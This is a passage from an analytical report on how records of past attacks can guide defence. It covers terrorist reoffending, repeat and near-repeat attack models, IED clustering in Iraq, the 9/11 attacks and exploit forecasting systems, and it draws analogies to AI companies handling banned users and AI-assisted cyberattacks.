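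Some people can also be at much higher risk even when the average is low. Vande Velde and Mine found that people with more than ten earlier convictions had about 21 times the risk of those with none at any given moment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 5 to 86, and covers any new offense, including traffic crimes. Among repeat offenders in the Jerusalem study, each earlier imprisonment for a security offense raised the risk of another by about 24%, while each earlier imprisonment for ordinary crime lowered it by about as much.

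### Supervision and ongoing conflict

Authorities closely monitor released terrorists, which may be one reason so few reoffend. In Britain, police, prisons and probation officers manage them jointly. They can require electronic tags and curfews, restrict contacts and internet use, and send people back to prison for breaking the rules. In the United States, courts sentenced 78% of the people in Hodwitz's database to supervision after release, for an average of 7.7 years.

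Hodwitz concludes that strict supervision is unwarranted because so few people reoffend and their new crimes tend to be minor. The data alone can't support that conclusion, since most of these people were sentenced to supervision. If supervision works, we would expect a low rate, and relaxing it could raise that rate.

Silke and Morrison think supervision explains only part of the result, because 13% of serious sex offenders under the same British arrangements reoffend within a year. They also point out that terrorists usually have political goals and, on average, fewer mental health problems than other violent criminals. These explanations are plausible, but the 3% for terrorists includes only terrorism, so the comparison with sex offenders is weaker than it looks if the 13% includes all kinds of crime.

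The Guantanamo figures suggest that conditions on release reduce re-engagement. After January 2009, the United States required receiving countries to agree to security measures for each transfer. ODNI has confirmed re-engagement by 7.2% of the 207 people transferred since then, compared with 22.9% of those transferred earlier. However, the later group has had less time to re-engage, and officials reviewed the remaining detainees' cases before deciding whom to transfer. ODNI judges that the conditions have probably deterred many people, though not the most determined.

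Convicted terrorists also seem less likely to offend again once the conflict has ended. Britain released 453 paramilitary prisoners in Northern Ireland under the 1998 peace agreement, and by 2011 it had recalled ten of them (2.2%) to prison over alleged terrorism. Altier and colleagues found high rates of return to terrorism except when a whole group had chosen to disarm. An organization that is still fighting can take former members back, and in the Jerusalem study first-time prisoners linked to Fatah or Hamas had about four times the risk of those with no known affiliation.

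A new war can lead people who seemed to have stopped to offend again. Of the 27 people who returned to terrorism in the study of Belgian judgments, 24 had at least one offense linked to Syria. Some were in their forties or fifties and might never have reoffended without that war. Silke and Morrison argue that rates are low during ongoing conflicts too, but one of their examples is Saudi Arabia, where official estimates run from 2% to 20%. A rate measured in quiet years may understate reoffending during a war.

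### Attackers the authorities already knew

The share of attackers who have a record is different from the share of people with a record who attack. A dataset of 269 convictions and attacks involving Islamist terrorism in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2015 shows how much the first share depends on what "known" means.

| Earlier record of the offender | Cases | Running share of all 269 |
|---|---|---|
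| Terrorism conviction in the UK | 10 | 3.7% |
| Terrorism-related conviction abroad | 3 | 4.8% |
| Other crime with an apparent extremist element | 12 | 9.3% |
| Any other crime | 44 | 25.7% |

A list of convicted terrorists would have included fewer than one in 20 of these offenders. A list of everyone with a criminal record would have included about a quarter, but also an enormous number of people who had no involvement in terrorism. In Belgium, 46% of the people Vande Velde and Mine studied had a conviction before their terrorism offense, most often for a traffic violation. Those convictions would have been almost useless for picking them out, even though they meant that the authorities already knew nearly half the group.

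Few terrorist plots and attacks also involved someone with an earlier terrorism conviction. A database of more than 300 Islamist plots and attacks in Europe from January 2014 to April 2020 contained 12, or less than 4%, in which at least one participant had an earlier European conviction for terrorism, although the researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the 12 caused deaths or injuries, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, which killed 12 people.

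The share has been much higher elsewhere. In Indonesia, 30% of those arrested in raids in 2010 had already been in prison for terrorism, although rough estimates put the recidivism rate of terrorists at about 15%. Both figures can be correct because the share of returners also depends on the number of newcomers, as in the earlier example of a hypothetical AI service.

Authorities may know of an attacker beforehand without monitoring him. Cherif Kouachi, one of the *Charlie Hebdo* attackers, had a terrorism conviction from 2008. French authorities stopped monitoring him in July 2014, six months before the attack, because they had found no new terrorist activity and judged other suspects more dangerous. Armed British police were following Sudesh Amman when he began stabbing people in London in February 2020, ten days after his release from prison. He injured two people before they shot him.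 Police can watch only a few people this closely at a time, so authorities must rank the people on their lists.

### Prison sentences and account bans

The 3% rate may be a poor estimate of the share of users banned by an AI company who will try again, because prison is a far heavier sanction than a ban. In Hodwitz's database, 88% of those sentenced went to prison, for an average of 12.5 years, and most also faced supervision afterward. A banned user stays free, keeps the same skills and contacts, and can try to open another account that day or switch to another company's model. Prison may reduce reoffending simply by making new offenses harder to commit, which a ban does only weakly.

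People who misuse AI also differ from convicted terrorists. Many want money, and ordinary criminals return to crime far more often than terrorists return to terrorism. But the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans include many whose owners may never have intended serious harm, so a single return rate for all of them would mean little. The rate for users banned over serious misuse is likely to be higher than for convicted terrorists, but the terrorism studies can't be used to estimate how much higher.

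Reoffending by banned users would also be harder to measure. A court knows whom it has convicted, but a company may mistake a banned user with a new name and payment card for a new customer. A low count of returns could therefore mean that the bans worked or that the company failed to recognize the people who came back. The company could still borrow the researchers' methods by measuring time from the ban, treating recent bans as censored, and reporting confirmed and suspected returns separately.

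If the company uses the terrorism figures as a prior, it should give them little weight. The later Belgian study, the figures for England and Wales and the Dutch study together recorded 24 returns to terrorism among 792 people, or 3%. Suppose the company counts those 792 people as its own cases and then finds that 15 of 50 banned fraudsters have come back. Its updated estimate would be 39/842, or 4.6%, even though 30% of the banned fraudsters returned. If it gave the 3% prior the weight of only ten cases, the estimate would be 25.5%.

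## Whether attackers return to the same targets and methods

An attack can be repeated even if the person behind it is dead or in prison, because someone else can choose the same target or copy the method. Criminologists call a further offense against the same person, place or organization repeat victimization. They developed much of the theory by studying burglary, where a home's risk of another break-in is highest just after the first and then falls.

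### Boosts and flags

*Repeat Personal Victimization* (Tseloni and Pease, 2003) discusses two explanations for repeat victimization. The first offense may raise the chance of another (a "boost"), or it may only reveal a risk that already existed (a "flag").

Boosts depend on what offenders learn. A burglar who has been inside a house knows how to get in and what is left to steal, though this knowledge goes out of date. *The Battle for Baghdad* (Braithwaite and Johnson, 2014) explains that some of it also applies to neighboring houses, which tend to be similar. Burglaries are therefore often followed by others close by and soon afterward, called near repeats. The risk typically rises within about 200 meters for about two weeks. Interviews with burglars and police records of solved cases support the idea that the same offenders return. If flags are the explanation, a house with a hidden back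 door may instead attract a series of burglars who don't know about each other.

Both explanations can fit the same records. Suppose a city has 1,000 possible targets. Each month, 100 exposed targets each have a 20% chance of being attacked, and the other 900 each have a 1% chance. Attackers will hit about 29 targets a month. About four of those, or 14%, will be attacked again the next month, compared with 2.6% of the targets that weren't attacked. An attack appears to raise a target's risk more than fivefold, even though no attack in this example affects the next.

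Now suppose that all 1,000 targets are equally attractive. Each normally has a 2.6% chance of being attacked in a given month, which rises to 14% in the month after an attack. Attackers will again hit about 29 targets a month, and an analyst with two months of records will see the same attack rates of 14% and 2.6%. With a third month of records, the analyst can tell the explanations apart, as the table shows.

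| | Flags | Boosts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per month | 29 | 29 |
| Risk in the month after an attack | 14% | 14% |
| Risk one month later, if no second attack has occurred | 13% | 2.6% |
| Monthly attacks on the previous month's 29 victims | 4 | 4 |
| Monthly attacks on the 100 most exposed targets (or any 100, if all are alike) | 20 | 3 |

The value of hardening depends on why attacks repeat, as the last two rows show. Permanently hardening 100 targets covers 20 of the 29 attacks if some targets are more exposed and the defender can find them, but only three if all targets are alike. A temporary surge, such as a month of extra guards at every place that attackers have just hit, covers four under either explanation. Surges are therefore the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know why attacks repeat, though hardening could cover far more.

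When a thief steals a customer's access key, an AI company has to decide how long to watch for further thefts. A few weeks of close monitoring may be enough if thieves come back because they have learned their way around the customer's systems. But if they come because the customer keeps leaving keys in public code, the risk will last until the customer stops.

Real records are harder to interpret than this example. Farrell, Sousa and Weisel point out that the length of the observation period affects the share of repeats a study captures. A target's attractiveness can also change. If a house is empty for three weeks and several burglars notice, its records will look like those of a house with a three-week boost.

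Burglary researchers have found signs that repeat burglaries reflect both lasting differences between homes and a temporary boost in risk after a burglary. *Measuring and Modeling Repeat and Near-Repeat Burglary Effects* found that in Long Beach, California, lasting differences alone could not explain the timing of repeat burglaries, but a boost could. In *Repeat Burglary in a Perth Suburb*, Morgan found that both long-term risk factors and the short-term influence of earlier burglaries mattered in one Australian suburb.

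### A background rate plus a boost

Self-exciting point processes put both ideas into one formula. They combine a background rate with a boost that follows each event and then decays, much as aftershocks follow an earthquake. Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, applied a daily version to terrorism in Indonesia and East Timor. They counted days with at least one attack, because terrorists often strike several places at once. The formula for day t is

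X(t) = B + α × [g(t − t₁) + g(t − t₂) + …]

B is the background rate, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the earlier attack days. Each attack day leads to an average of α further attack days, and a share g(u) of them comes u days later. The chance of at least one attack on day t is 1 − e^(−X(t)), which is close to X(t) when X(t) is small.

From 1994 to 2000, 250 attacks occurred on 158 days. The best-fitting model had a background rate of about 0.012 per day and an α of 0.89. Half of the further attack days came within 16 days, but some took much longer, which raised the average delay to about 38 days.

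Suppose an attack ends a long quiet period. In the fitted model, about 14% of the further attack days come on the next day, so the boost for that day is 0.89 × 0.1375, or 0.122. Adding the background gives 0.134, which means a 13% chance of an attack that day. The table shows the risk over time if no new attack occurs.

| Days since the attack | Background | Boost | Chance of an attack that day |
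|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.122 | 13% |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 1.9% |
| Many months | 0.012 | about 0 | 1.2% |

The risk of another attack is ten times the background level on the first day after an attack and less than three times that level after a week. The increases from separate attacks add up, so a second attack on day 7 would raise the chance of an attack on day 8 to about 14%.

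At the background rate alone, there would have been about 31 attack days in those seven years instead of 158. The model therefore links about four-fifths of the attack days to earlier ones, but this does not prove that the earlier attacks caused them. Porter and White acknowledge that a changing background rate can also produce clusters. Adding a trend and a seasonal cycle to the background rate did not improve their self-exciting model, but such smooth curves could not capture a sudden crisis. Such a crisis probably occurred in 1999, when East Timor's vote for independence set off a wave of violence.

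The self-exciting model still forecast well. Porter and White used it to predict attacks for each day from 2001 to 2007, updating it as they went, and it did better than every model that wasn't self-exciting. A model with a steady upward trend did worse than one with a constant rate, because attacks peaked around the end of 2000 and then declined. The self-exciting model adjusted quickly to the decline. A forecaster can use such a model without knowing why attacks cluster, but a defender choosing between a surge and hardening needs to know the reason.

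*Terrorism Risk, Resilience and Volatility* (White, Porter and Mazerolle, 2013) used self-exciting models, in which each attack raises the chance of further attacks, to compare Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. *Endogenous and exogenous effects in self‐exciting process models of terrorist activity* (Ruggeri, Porter and White, 2025) allows the size of that increase to vary from one attack to another.

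### Roadside bombs in Iraq

The Indonesian model covers when attacks happened but not where. *Space Time Dynamics of Insurgent Activity in Iraq* (Townsley, Johnson and Ratcliffe, 2008) examines both for 916 attacks with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), or homemade bombs, between February and April 2004.

The researchers used a form of the Knox test, a method developed in the 1960s to find out whether a disease spreads from case to case. They compared every attack with every other, about 419,000 pairs in all, and counted the pairs that were close in both space and time. They then shuffled the dates among the attacks and recounted, 999 times, to estimate how many close pairs to expect if an attack's place and date were unrelated. Each place keeps its own number of attacks in every shuffle, so a road that is always dangerous can't produce an excess of close pairs by itself.

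More pairs of bombings were close together in space and time than expected, and the risk of another bombing was highest within one kilometer and two days of an earlier one. The researchers left out pairs at exactly the same location, so the result is evidence of repeat attacks nearby, not of returns to the same spot. They suggested a quick local response lasting only a few days. This would also suit residents, whose vigilance tends to fade. The researchers withheld more precise distances to keep insurgents from adapting.

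Braithwaite and Johnson (2011), in *Space–Time Modeling of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq*, found a similar pattern among 3,775 IED explosions in the first half of 2005, with the strongest clustering within about 1.5 kilometers and two weeks. Retaliation for raids and searches probably doesn't explain the clusters, because military operations followed bombings somewhat more consistently than bombings followed operations.

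The Knox test rules out only fixed differences between places as an explanation for clustering. If convoys used one road for two weeks and then switched to another, bombings could cluster along each road in turn even if no bombing influenced the next.

In *The Battle for Baghdad*, Braithwaite and Johnson tried to measure the boost and the lasting differences together. They divided the city into 3,456 one-kilometer-wide squares and modeled which would have a bombing in a given week, using 26 weeks of data on 666 explosions. When they considered only the history of attacks, each bombing in a square multiplied the odds of another there the next week by 3.43. After they accounted for roads, population, a military garrison and recent military operations, the figure fell to 2.39. A major road multiplied the odds by about seven. If a square had a 1% weekly chance of a bombing, a bombing the week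 before would raise that chance to 2.4%, while a major road would raise it to 6.7%.

Braithwaite and Johnson conclude that lasting differences between places give the most compelling account. Their model with only fixed features did fit better than the one with only past bombings, scoring 5,734 against 5,956 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. The model that combined everything scored 5,538. They call this improvement marginal, but it is a difference of 196, and statisticians usually treat a difference of ten as strong evidence, so recent attacks clearly helped to predict the next ones.

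The true boost may be smaller than 2.39, because the researchers could not account for everything that made a place attractive to attackers. For example, they had no usable map of where ethnic groups lived, although much of the sectarian violence reportedly occurred along the borders between neighborhoods. These results favor permanent protection along Baghdad's main roads, with extra protection for a short time after each attack.

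### Keeping a method and changing it

Insurgents in Iraq used IEDs far more than any other weapon. IED attacks made up 42% of the 2,168 incidents in Townsley and colleagues' data. According to reports that Braithwaite and Johnson cite, IEDs had caused about 63% of coalition casualties by the end of 2007. They were cheap and easy to use, and insurgents could make them from materials used in farming and paint production, despite controls on commercial explosives. An analyst who predicted in April 2004 that insurgents would keep using IEDs would have been right for years.

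Insurgents still changed their methods a good deal within this category. They hid bombs beside roads, put them in vehicles, set them off by remote control or carried them on their bodies. Equipment that jams a remote control does nothing against someone who carries the bomb to the target. As with rewritten malware, the apparent rate of reuse depends on how broadly the analyst defines a method.

Al Qaeda is a well-documented case of a group adopting a new method. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* describes a study reportedly led by Mohammed Atef, al Qaeda's chief of operations. It concluded that ordinary hijackings did not suit the group, because hijackers used them to bargain for prisoners rather than to kill large numbers of people. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, said the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had taught him that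 explosives could be troublesome and that he needed a more novel form of attack.

Mohammed proposed crashing planes into buildings when he met Osama bin Laden in 1996, but he needed al Qaeda's money, people and logistical support to carry it out, and bin Laden did not approve the plan until late 1998 or early 1999. Over those years Mohammed also considered or proposed car bombs, assassinations and poisoning reservoirs. Most of these ideas came to nothing, so a list of attacks that terrorists have discussed will include many more than they will carry out.

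Al Qaeda also kept using bombs, attacking two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000 and a French oil tanker in 2002. Bombing remained a good forecast for most of its operations, even though the group was capable of a radically new attack.

One group's history is not enough to estimate how often terrorists innovate, and much of this account comes from reports of interrogations that the 9/11 Commission could neither attend nor control. Still, it suggests that a change of method is more likely when the existing one no longer serves the group's goal, someone has worked out an alternative, and an organization has the resources to try it.

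### The World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001

In February 1993, Ramzi Yousef and his associates set off a bomb beneath the World Trade Center. In September 2001, al Qaeda destroyed both towers with hijacked airliners. The planners of the two attacks were connected. Defenders could have learned from the first attack that the World Trade Center might be attacked again, but not that the method would be hijacked airliners.

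A record of past targets would have put the World Trade Center near the top of the list. Mohammed wanted to damage the American economy and saw New York as its capital, so he had a lasting reason to choose the towers. A flag explains the second attack better than a boost does, because the attacks were eight and a half years apart and a boost like the Indonesian one would have faded within a year. By July 1995, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the intelligence agencies had warned of attacks in the United States and named Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation as vulnerable. But someone who expected another bombing would have tried to keep explosives out of the towers, which would not have stopped an airliner.

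A record of actors would have included Mohammed if it was not limited to convictions. He was Yousef's uncle, had wired $660 to one of the 1993 conspirators and had planned with Yousef to bomb 12 American airliners over the Pacific. By January 1996 he knew US authorities were after him, and he fled to Afghanistan. Prosecutors convicted Yousef and several others over the 1993 bombing and related plots, as the 9/11 Commission recounts, but Mohammed remained free to plan another attack.

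Knowing who the planner was would not have been enough to identify most of the people he sent. The intelligence agencies had noticed two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, in January 2000, but no one alerted the FBI or the immigration service to look for them, and both entered the country that month. Still, the 9/11 Commission doubts that putting them on a watchlist would have prevented the attacks by itself, and al Qaeda adapted when some operatives failed to get into the country.

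In aviation security, the record of past methods was misleading. In 1996, a government commission concentrated on bombs aboard planes, the method of the Pacific plot, and did not mention suicide hijackings. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not negotiate the release of prisoners. The analysts had correctly described what earlier hijackers wanted, but al Qaeda had a different goal.

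Before September 11, a count of deaths would have made al Qaeda look like a modest threat, since the group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Richard Clarke, the White House's senior counterterrorism adviser, wrote that one school of thought treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. A few months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center argued against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, which he said represented neither most terrorism nor most of the harm it caused. He was right that most attacks were not catastrophic, but September 11 showed that he was badly wrong about the harm. Even Clarke, who was trying to raise the alarm a week before the attacks, wrote of hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

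The parts of the new method had precedents. Terrorists had used trucks and a boat for suicide bombings. The Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995, one of Yousef's accomplices told the Philippine police that the two had talked about flying a plane into CIA headquarters, and in 1998 American agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash one into the World Trade Center. An analyst would have found almost nothing by counting complete methods, but would have found examples of each part by counting hijacked planes, suicidal attackers and vehicles used as weapons separately.

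These clues are easy to pick out in hindsight. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, since the government received tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. A defender who recombines parts of old methods will also list many attacks that never happen, so the list still needs ranking.

The 9/11 Commission identified four steps that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor for anticipating surprise attacks. The steps were to imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what signs the preparations would leave, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defenses against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission found that the agencies had not regularly applied these steps to al Qaeda, except in their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

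Applying the first step to hijacked planes would have shown that al Qaeda needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, which it had never had. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001, an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training. In August, the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." Neither the FBI report nor the briefing affected the warning system, because no one had set it up to look for pilots.

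This method may be less reliable than it looks in hindsight. The Commission knew which attack to imagine, and it could not say how many other imagined attacks would have needed the same attention. But some of the defenses it lists did not depend on predicting the new method of attack. A stronger cockpit door helps keep a hijacker from the controls whether he wants to bargain for prisoners or crash the plane, so the long record of ordinary hijackings was already a reason to install one.

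## How cyber defenders use records of past exploitation

Vulnerability management, the work of finding and fixing security flaws in software, is probably the most developed example of using base rates to guide defense. Defenders share a public catalog of flaws, collect daily evidence of which ones attackers use, and publish forecasts that outsiders can check.

Defenders need forecasts because their systems have far more flaws than they can fix. Each publicly disclosed flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, counted 39,917 CVEs published between March 17 and December 31, 2025, or about 138 a day. Defenders have to check whether each one affects their organization and, if it does, test and install the patch, often on systems that people are using. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing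 Signals*, cite a survey of more than 600 security professionals in which 67% felt they lacked the time to deal with every flaw.

Attackers never exploit most of these flaws, but the exact share depends on what counts as exploitation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 1,484 entries in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). That is roughly 0.5% of all published flaws. Empirical Security, which develops exploit forecasts, gives a much higher figure in *Introducing EPSS v4*. It had evidence of attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws every month, or around 5% of the 239,000 with a severity score. The company counts activity that a wide range of detection systems pick up, while CISA adds a flaw only if it meets stricter conditions. By either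 count, a defender who treats all flaws alike will spend nearly all of their effort on flaws that attackers are not using.

### The list of exploited flaws

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw to the catalog. The flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. CISA also counts failed attempts as exploitation, such as when an attacker runs malicious code against a system that turns out not to be vulnerable, or against a decoy set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems doesn't count, and neither does publishing code that shows how an attack would work.

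The list therefore records what attackers have tried, largely regardless of how bad the result would be. Until recently, it largely determined what US federal agencies had to patch first. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that sets priorities using the list and three other factors: whether the system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them.

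Under the directive, agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw on an exposed system if attackers can automate the exploit or gain total control with it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. They have 14 or 60 days to fix lower-risk flaws. Agencies must now also prioritize unlisted flaws on exposed systems, even before any attack, if attackers could exploit them automatically to take total control.

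CISA continues to add old flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Four of the six it added on August 26, 2026 were years old, including two from 2015 and one from 2019 (compliancehub.wiki, 2026). A flaw can go a decade without observed exploitation and still become useful to an attacker if some organizations have not fixed it.

### Forecasting the next exploit

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes a new estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. Koscinski and colleagues list some of its inputs: the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its technical characteristics, mentions of it online, and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. A machine-learning model finds which combinations of these features preceded exploitation. In effect, it builds a reference class for each flaw,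 so it can score flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

The usual alternative is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. It describes how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage that could do, but doesn't estimate whether anyone will. Empirical Security compared CVSS with EPSS on exploitation over 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws and covered 74.6% of those later exploited. EPSS achieved about the same coverage with 6% of flaws. About 47% of the flaws it selected were exploited, compared with about 6% under the CVSS rule.

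Those figures are for version 4. The current version, released on June 15, 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the model's score for ranking exploited flaws above the rest rose from 0.514 to 0.633. Random guessing scores about 0.025, and a perfect model scores 1. The developer ran these tests itself, using its own exploitation data.

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a harder test of version 4. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, removed flaws that CISA had already listed, and used each system to select 5% of the rest. They then checked which ones CISA listed over the next 180 days.

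| | Published March 17–December 31, 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each system could choose | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random choice | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better in 2025. CVSS gave so many flaws the same score of 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of its 1,919 places, but even the most favorable tie-breaking would have caught only nine flaws. In early 2026 CVSS caught one more flaw than EPSS, though different tie-breaking could have given it anywhere from one to five. Eleven flaws are too few to show whether EPSS had become less accurate.

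Both systems did better than random selection, but in each period they missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed. Fewer than 1% of the flaws that EPSS selected appeared on the list within 180 days. This is much lower than the 47% in the developer's test, mainly because CISA's list is much narrower than the company's exploitation data and because Martinuz and Ceravolo had removed the flaws already on the list.

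Koscinski and colleagues are more critical, concluding that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation. Fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them. But 50% is a high threshold for forecasting a rare event. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data had a score of only 3.5% a week after publication, yet that put it in the top 5%. By day 30 its score had risen to 63.8%, and CISA listed it almost two months later. A defender who ranked flaws by their scores would have looked at it in the first week, sooner than one who waited for a score of 50%.

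### Why attackers keep an exploit that works

EPSS finds patterns in what attackers do but doesn't explain them. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) offers an explanation for the behavior of mass attackers, who target many similar machines rather than a particular victim. Building a reliable exploit takes a lot of work, while disguising an existing one to get past antivirus software takes little and is easy to automate. A mass attacker should therefore keep using an old exploit until patching has removed too many of its targets.

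In the model, owners patch their machines at a rate λ, so the number still vulnerable after time t shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). The attacker earns r from each compromised machine and discounts future income at a rate δ. A new exploit costs C to build and makes M additional machines vulnerable. The best time to introduce it is

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

The wait is longer when the exploit costs more and shorter when it reaches more new machines. The table gives the wait for different values of C/r, the cost of the exploit divided by the income from one machine. Here λ and δ are both 1% per day, so half the machines are patched after about 69 days, and a new exploit would reach 1,000 more machines.

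| Relative cost of the new exploit (C/r) | Wait before introducing it |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 691 days |
| 1,000 | 621 days |
| 600 | 461 days |
| 510 | 230 days |
| 501 | None |

With these invented inputs, reducing the cost by a third, from 1,500 to 1,000, brings the new exploit forward by only ten weeks, but reducing it by another half removes the wait entirely. If the model is right and AI makes exploits cheaper to develop, attackers' habits could change little at first and then abruptly.

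Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million machines by July 2013. The dataset has about 2.3 million records, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on the same kind of machine. If attackers avoid unnecessary work, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first. Sometimes it should exploit a different flaw in another version of the same software, which gives the attacker new targets. It should almost never exploit a different flaw in the same version, because the first exploit already works on those machines.

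Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. For about 800 days after the first attack, a machine was more likely to face the same exploit again than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins. Attackers of office software never switched flaws during the period, and the results for servers were mixed.

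Internet Explorer was an exception to the pattern, since second flaws in the same version were more common than flaws in different versions. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of flaws whose published exploit code was nearly identical, so an attacker could rearrange the code for one to attack the other with almost no effort. When they removed the pair, the predicted order returned. Dropping an inconvenient case after seeing the results deserves some suspicion, but this one fits the theory, which predicts that attackers will add an exploit when it takes very little work.

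The evidence has other limits. The data don't identify attackers, so a record may pair attacks by two unrelated people. The statistical model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Attackers might reuse exploits because few people can write new ones or because suppliers are hard to find, rather than because they prefer to avoid the work. AI could weaken all of these reasons, so they have much the same implication for a defender. The findings don't cover groups that study one valuable target and build an attack for it.

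For mass attacks, Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one exploit in wide use may reduce risk almost as much as updating the whole system, and at less cost. The argument for a misuse classifier that recognizes a common method is similar. Both arguments depend on attackers being slow to switch methods once the defense works.

### Repeat victims and returning groups

Mass attackers target machines that run a vulnerable version of some software, whether or not those machines were attacked before. A machine that stays unpatched will be attacked again, possibly by someone who knows nothing about the earlier attempt. In the terms criminologists use for burglary, the unpatched software is a flag, and the risk lasts until the owner patches it.

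A successful break-in can make another more likely, because the intruder may have stolen passwords or installed a hidden way back in, and patching the original flaw removes neither. CISA's 2026 directive therefore tells agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. A ransomware victim that only restores its files from backups is still exposed to both the original flaw and whatever the intruder left behind. Symantec's data can't show how much each contributes to repeat attacks, because they record attacks that its software detected, most of which presumably failed.

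Criminal groups can also return after the police act against them. In January 2021 police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. Emotet was active again by November. In February 2024 police led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers and website of LockBit, then among the most active ransomware groups. LockBit opened a new site within a week. The Hive ransomware group did not return under its own name after the FBI seized its servers in January 2023, but later that year a group called Hunters International appeared with much of Hive's code, which it said it had bought.

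These cases are well known partly because the groups or their methods came back, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They do show why it is misleading to count groups by name rather than track their methods. By that count, the Hive takedown was a success, even though Hive's code is still in use. Seized servers, like banned AI accounts, are much easier to replace than skills, code and criminal contacts. A takedown is likely to have a more lasting effect if it also leads to arrests or makes a group's partners afraid to work with it.

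### Familiar weaknesses in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. FIRST, which publishes EPSS, similarly found that the number of flaws posing an immediate practical risk had not grown as fast as the total, according to SecurityBrief US. FIRST measured that number with CISA's list and EPSS scores above 10%.

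The work-averse model predicts this as long as exploits remain hard to develop. Attackers who already have a working exploit don't need most of the new flaws, so a defender who ranks flaws by likely exploitation can ignore much of the growth in their number.

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used AI agents built on software originally meant for authorized security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. A record of past methods would have been a good guide to what these attackers did, but not to how often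 they did it.

AI can greatly increase the harm from cyberattacks even if attackers keep using familiar methods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* breaks risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Because these factors multiply, expected harm would triple if AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate by half, even with no new techniques or attackers. The researchers estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased total risk in seven of their nine attack scenarios, with no one factor responsible for most of the increase. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which rest on the judgment of experts and of language models standing in for experts.

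A week after its report on familiar weaknesses, the NCSC warned that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability, even though the testers had not planted any flaws for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called this a significant step up and advised organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. The two statements are compatible because the report describes what attackers had done by November, while the warning concerns what they may soon be able to do.

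### When there is less time to react

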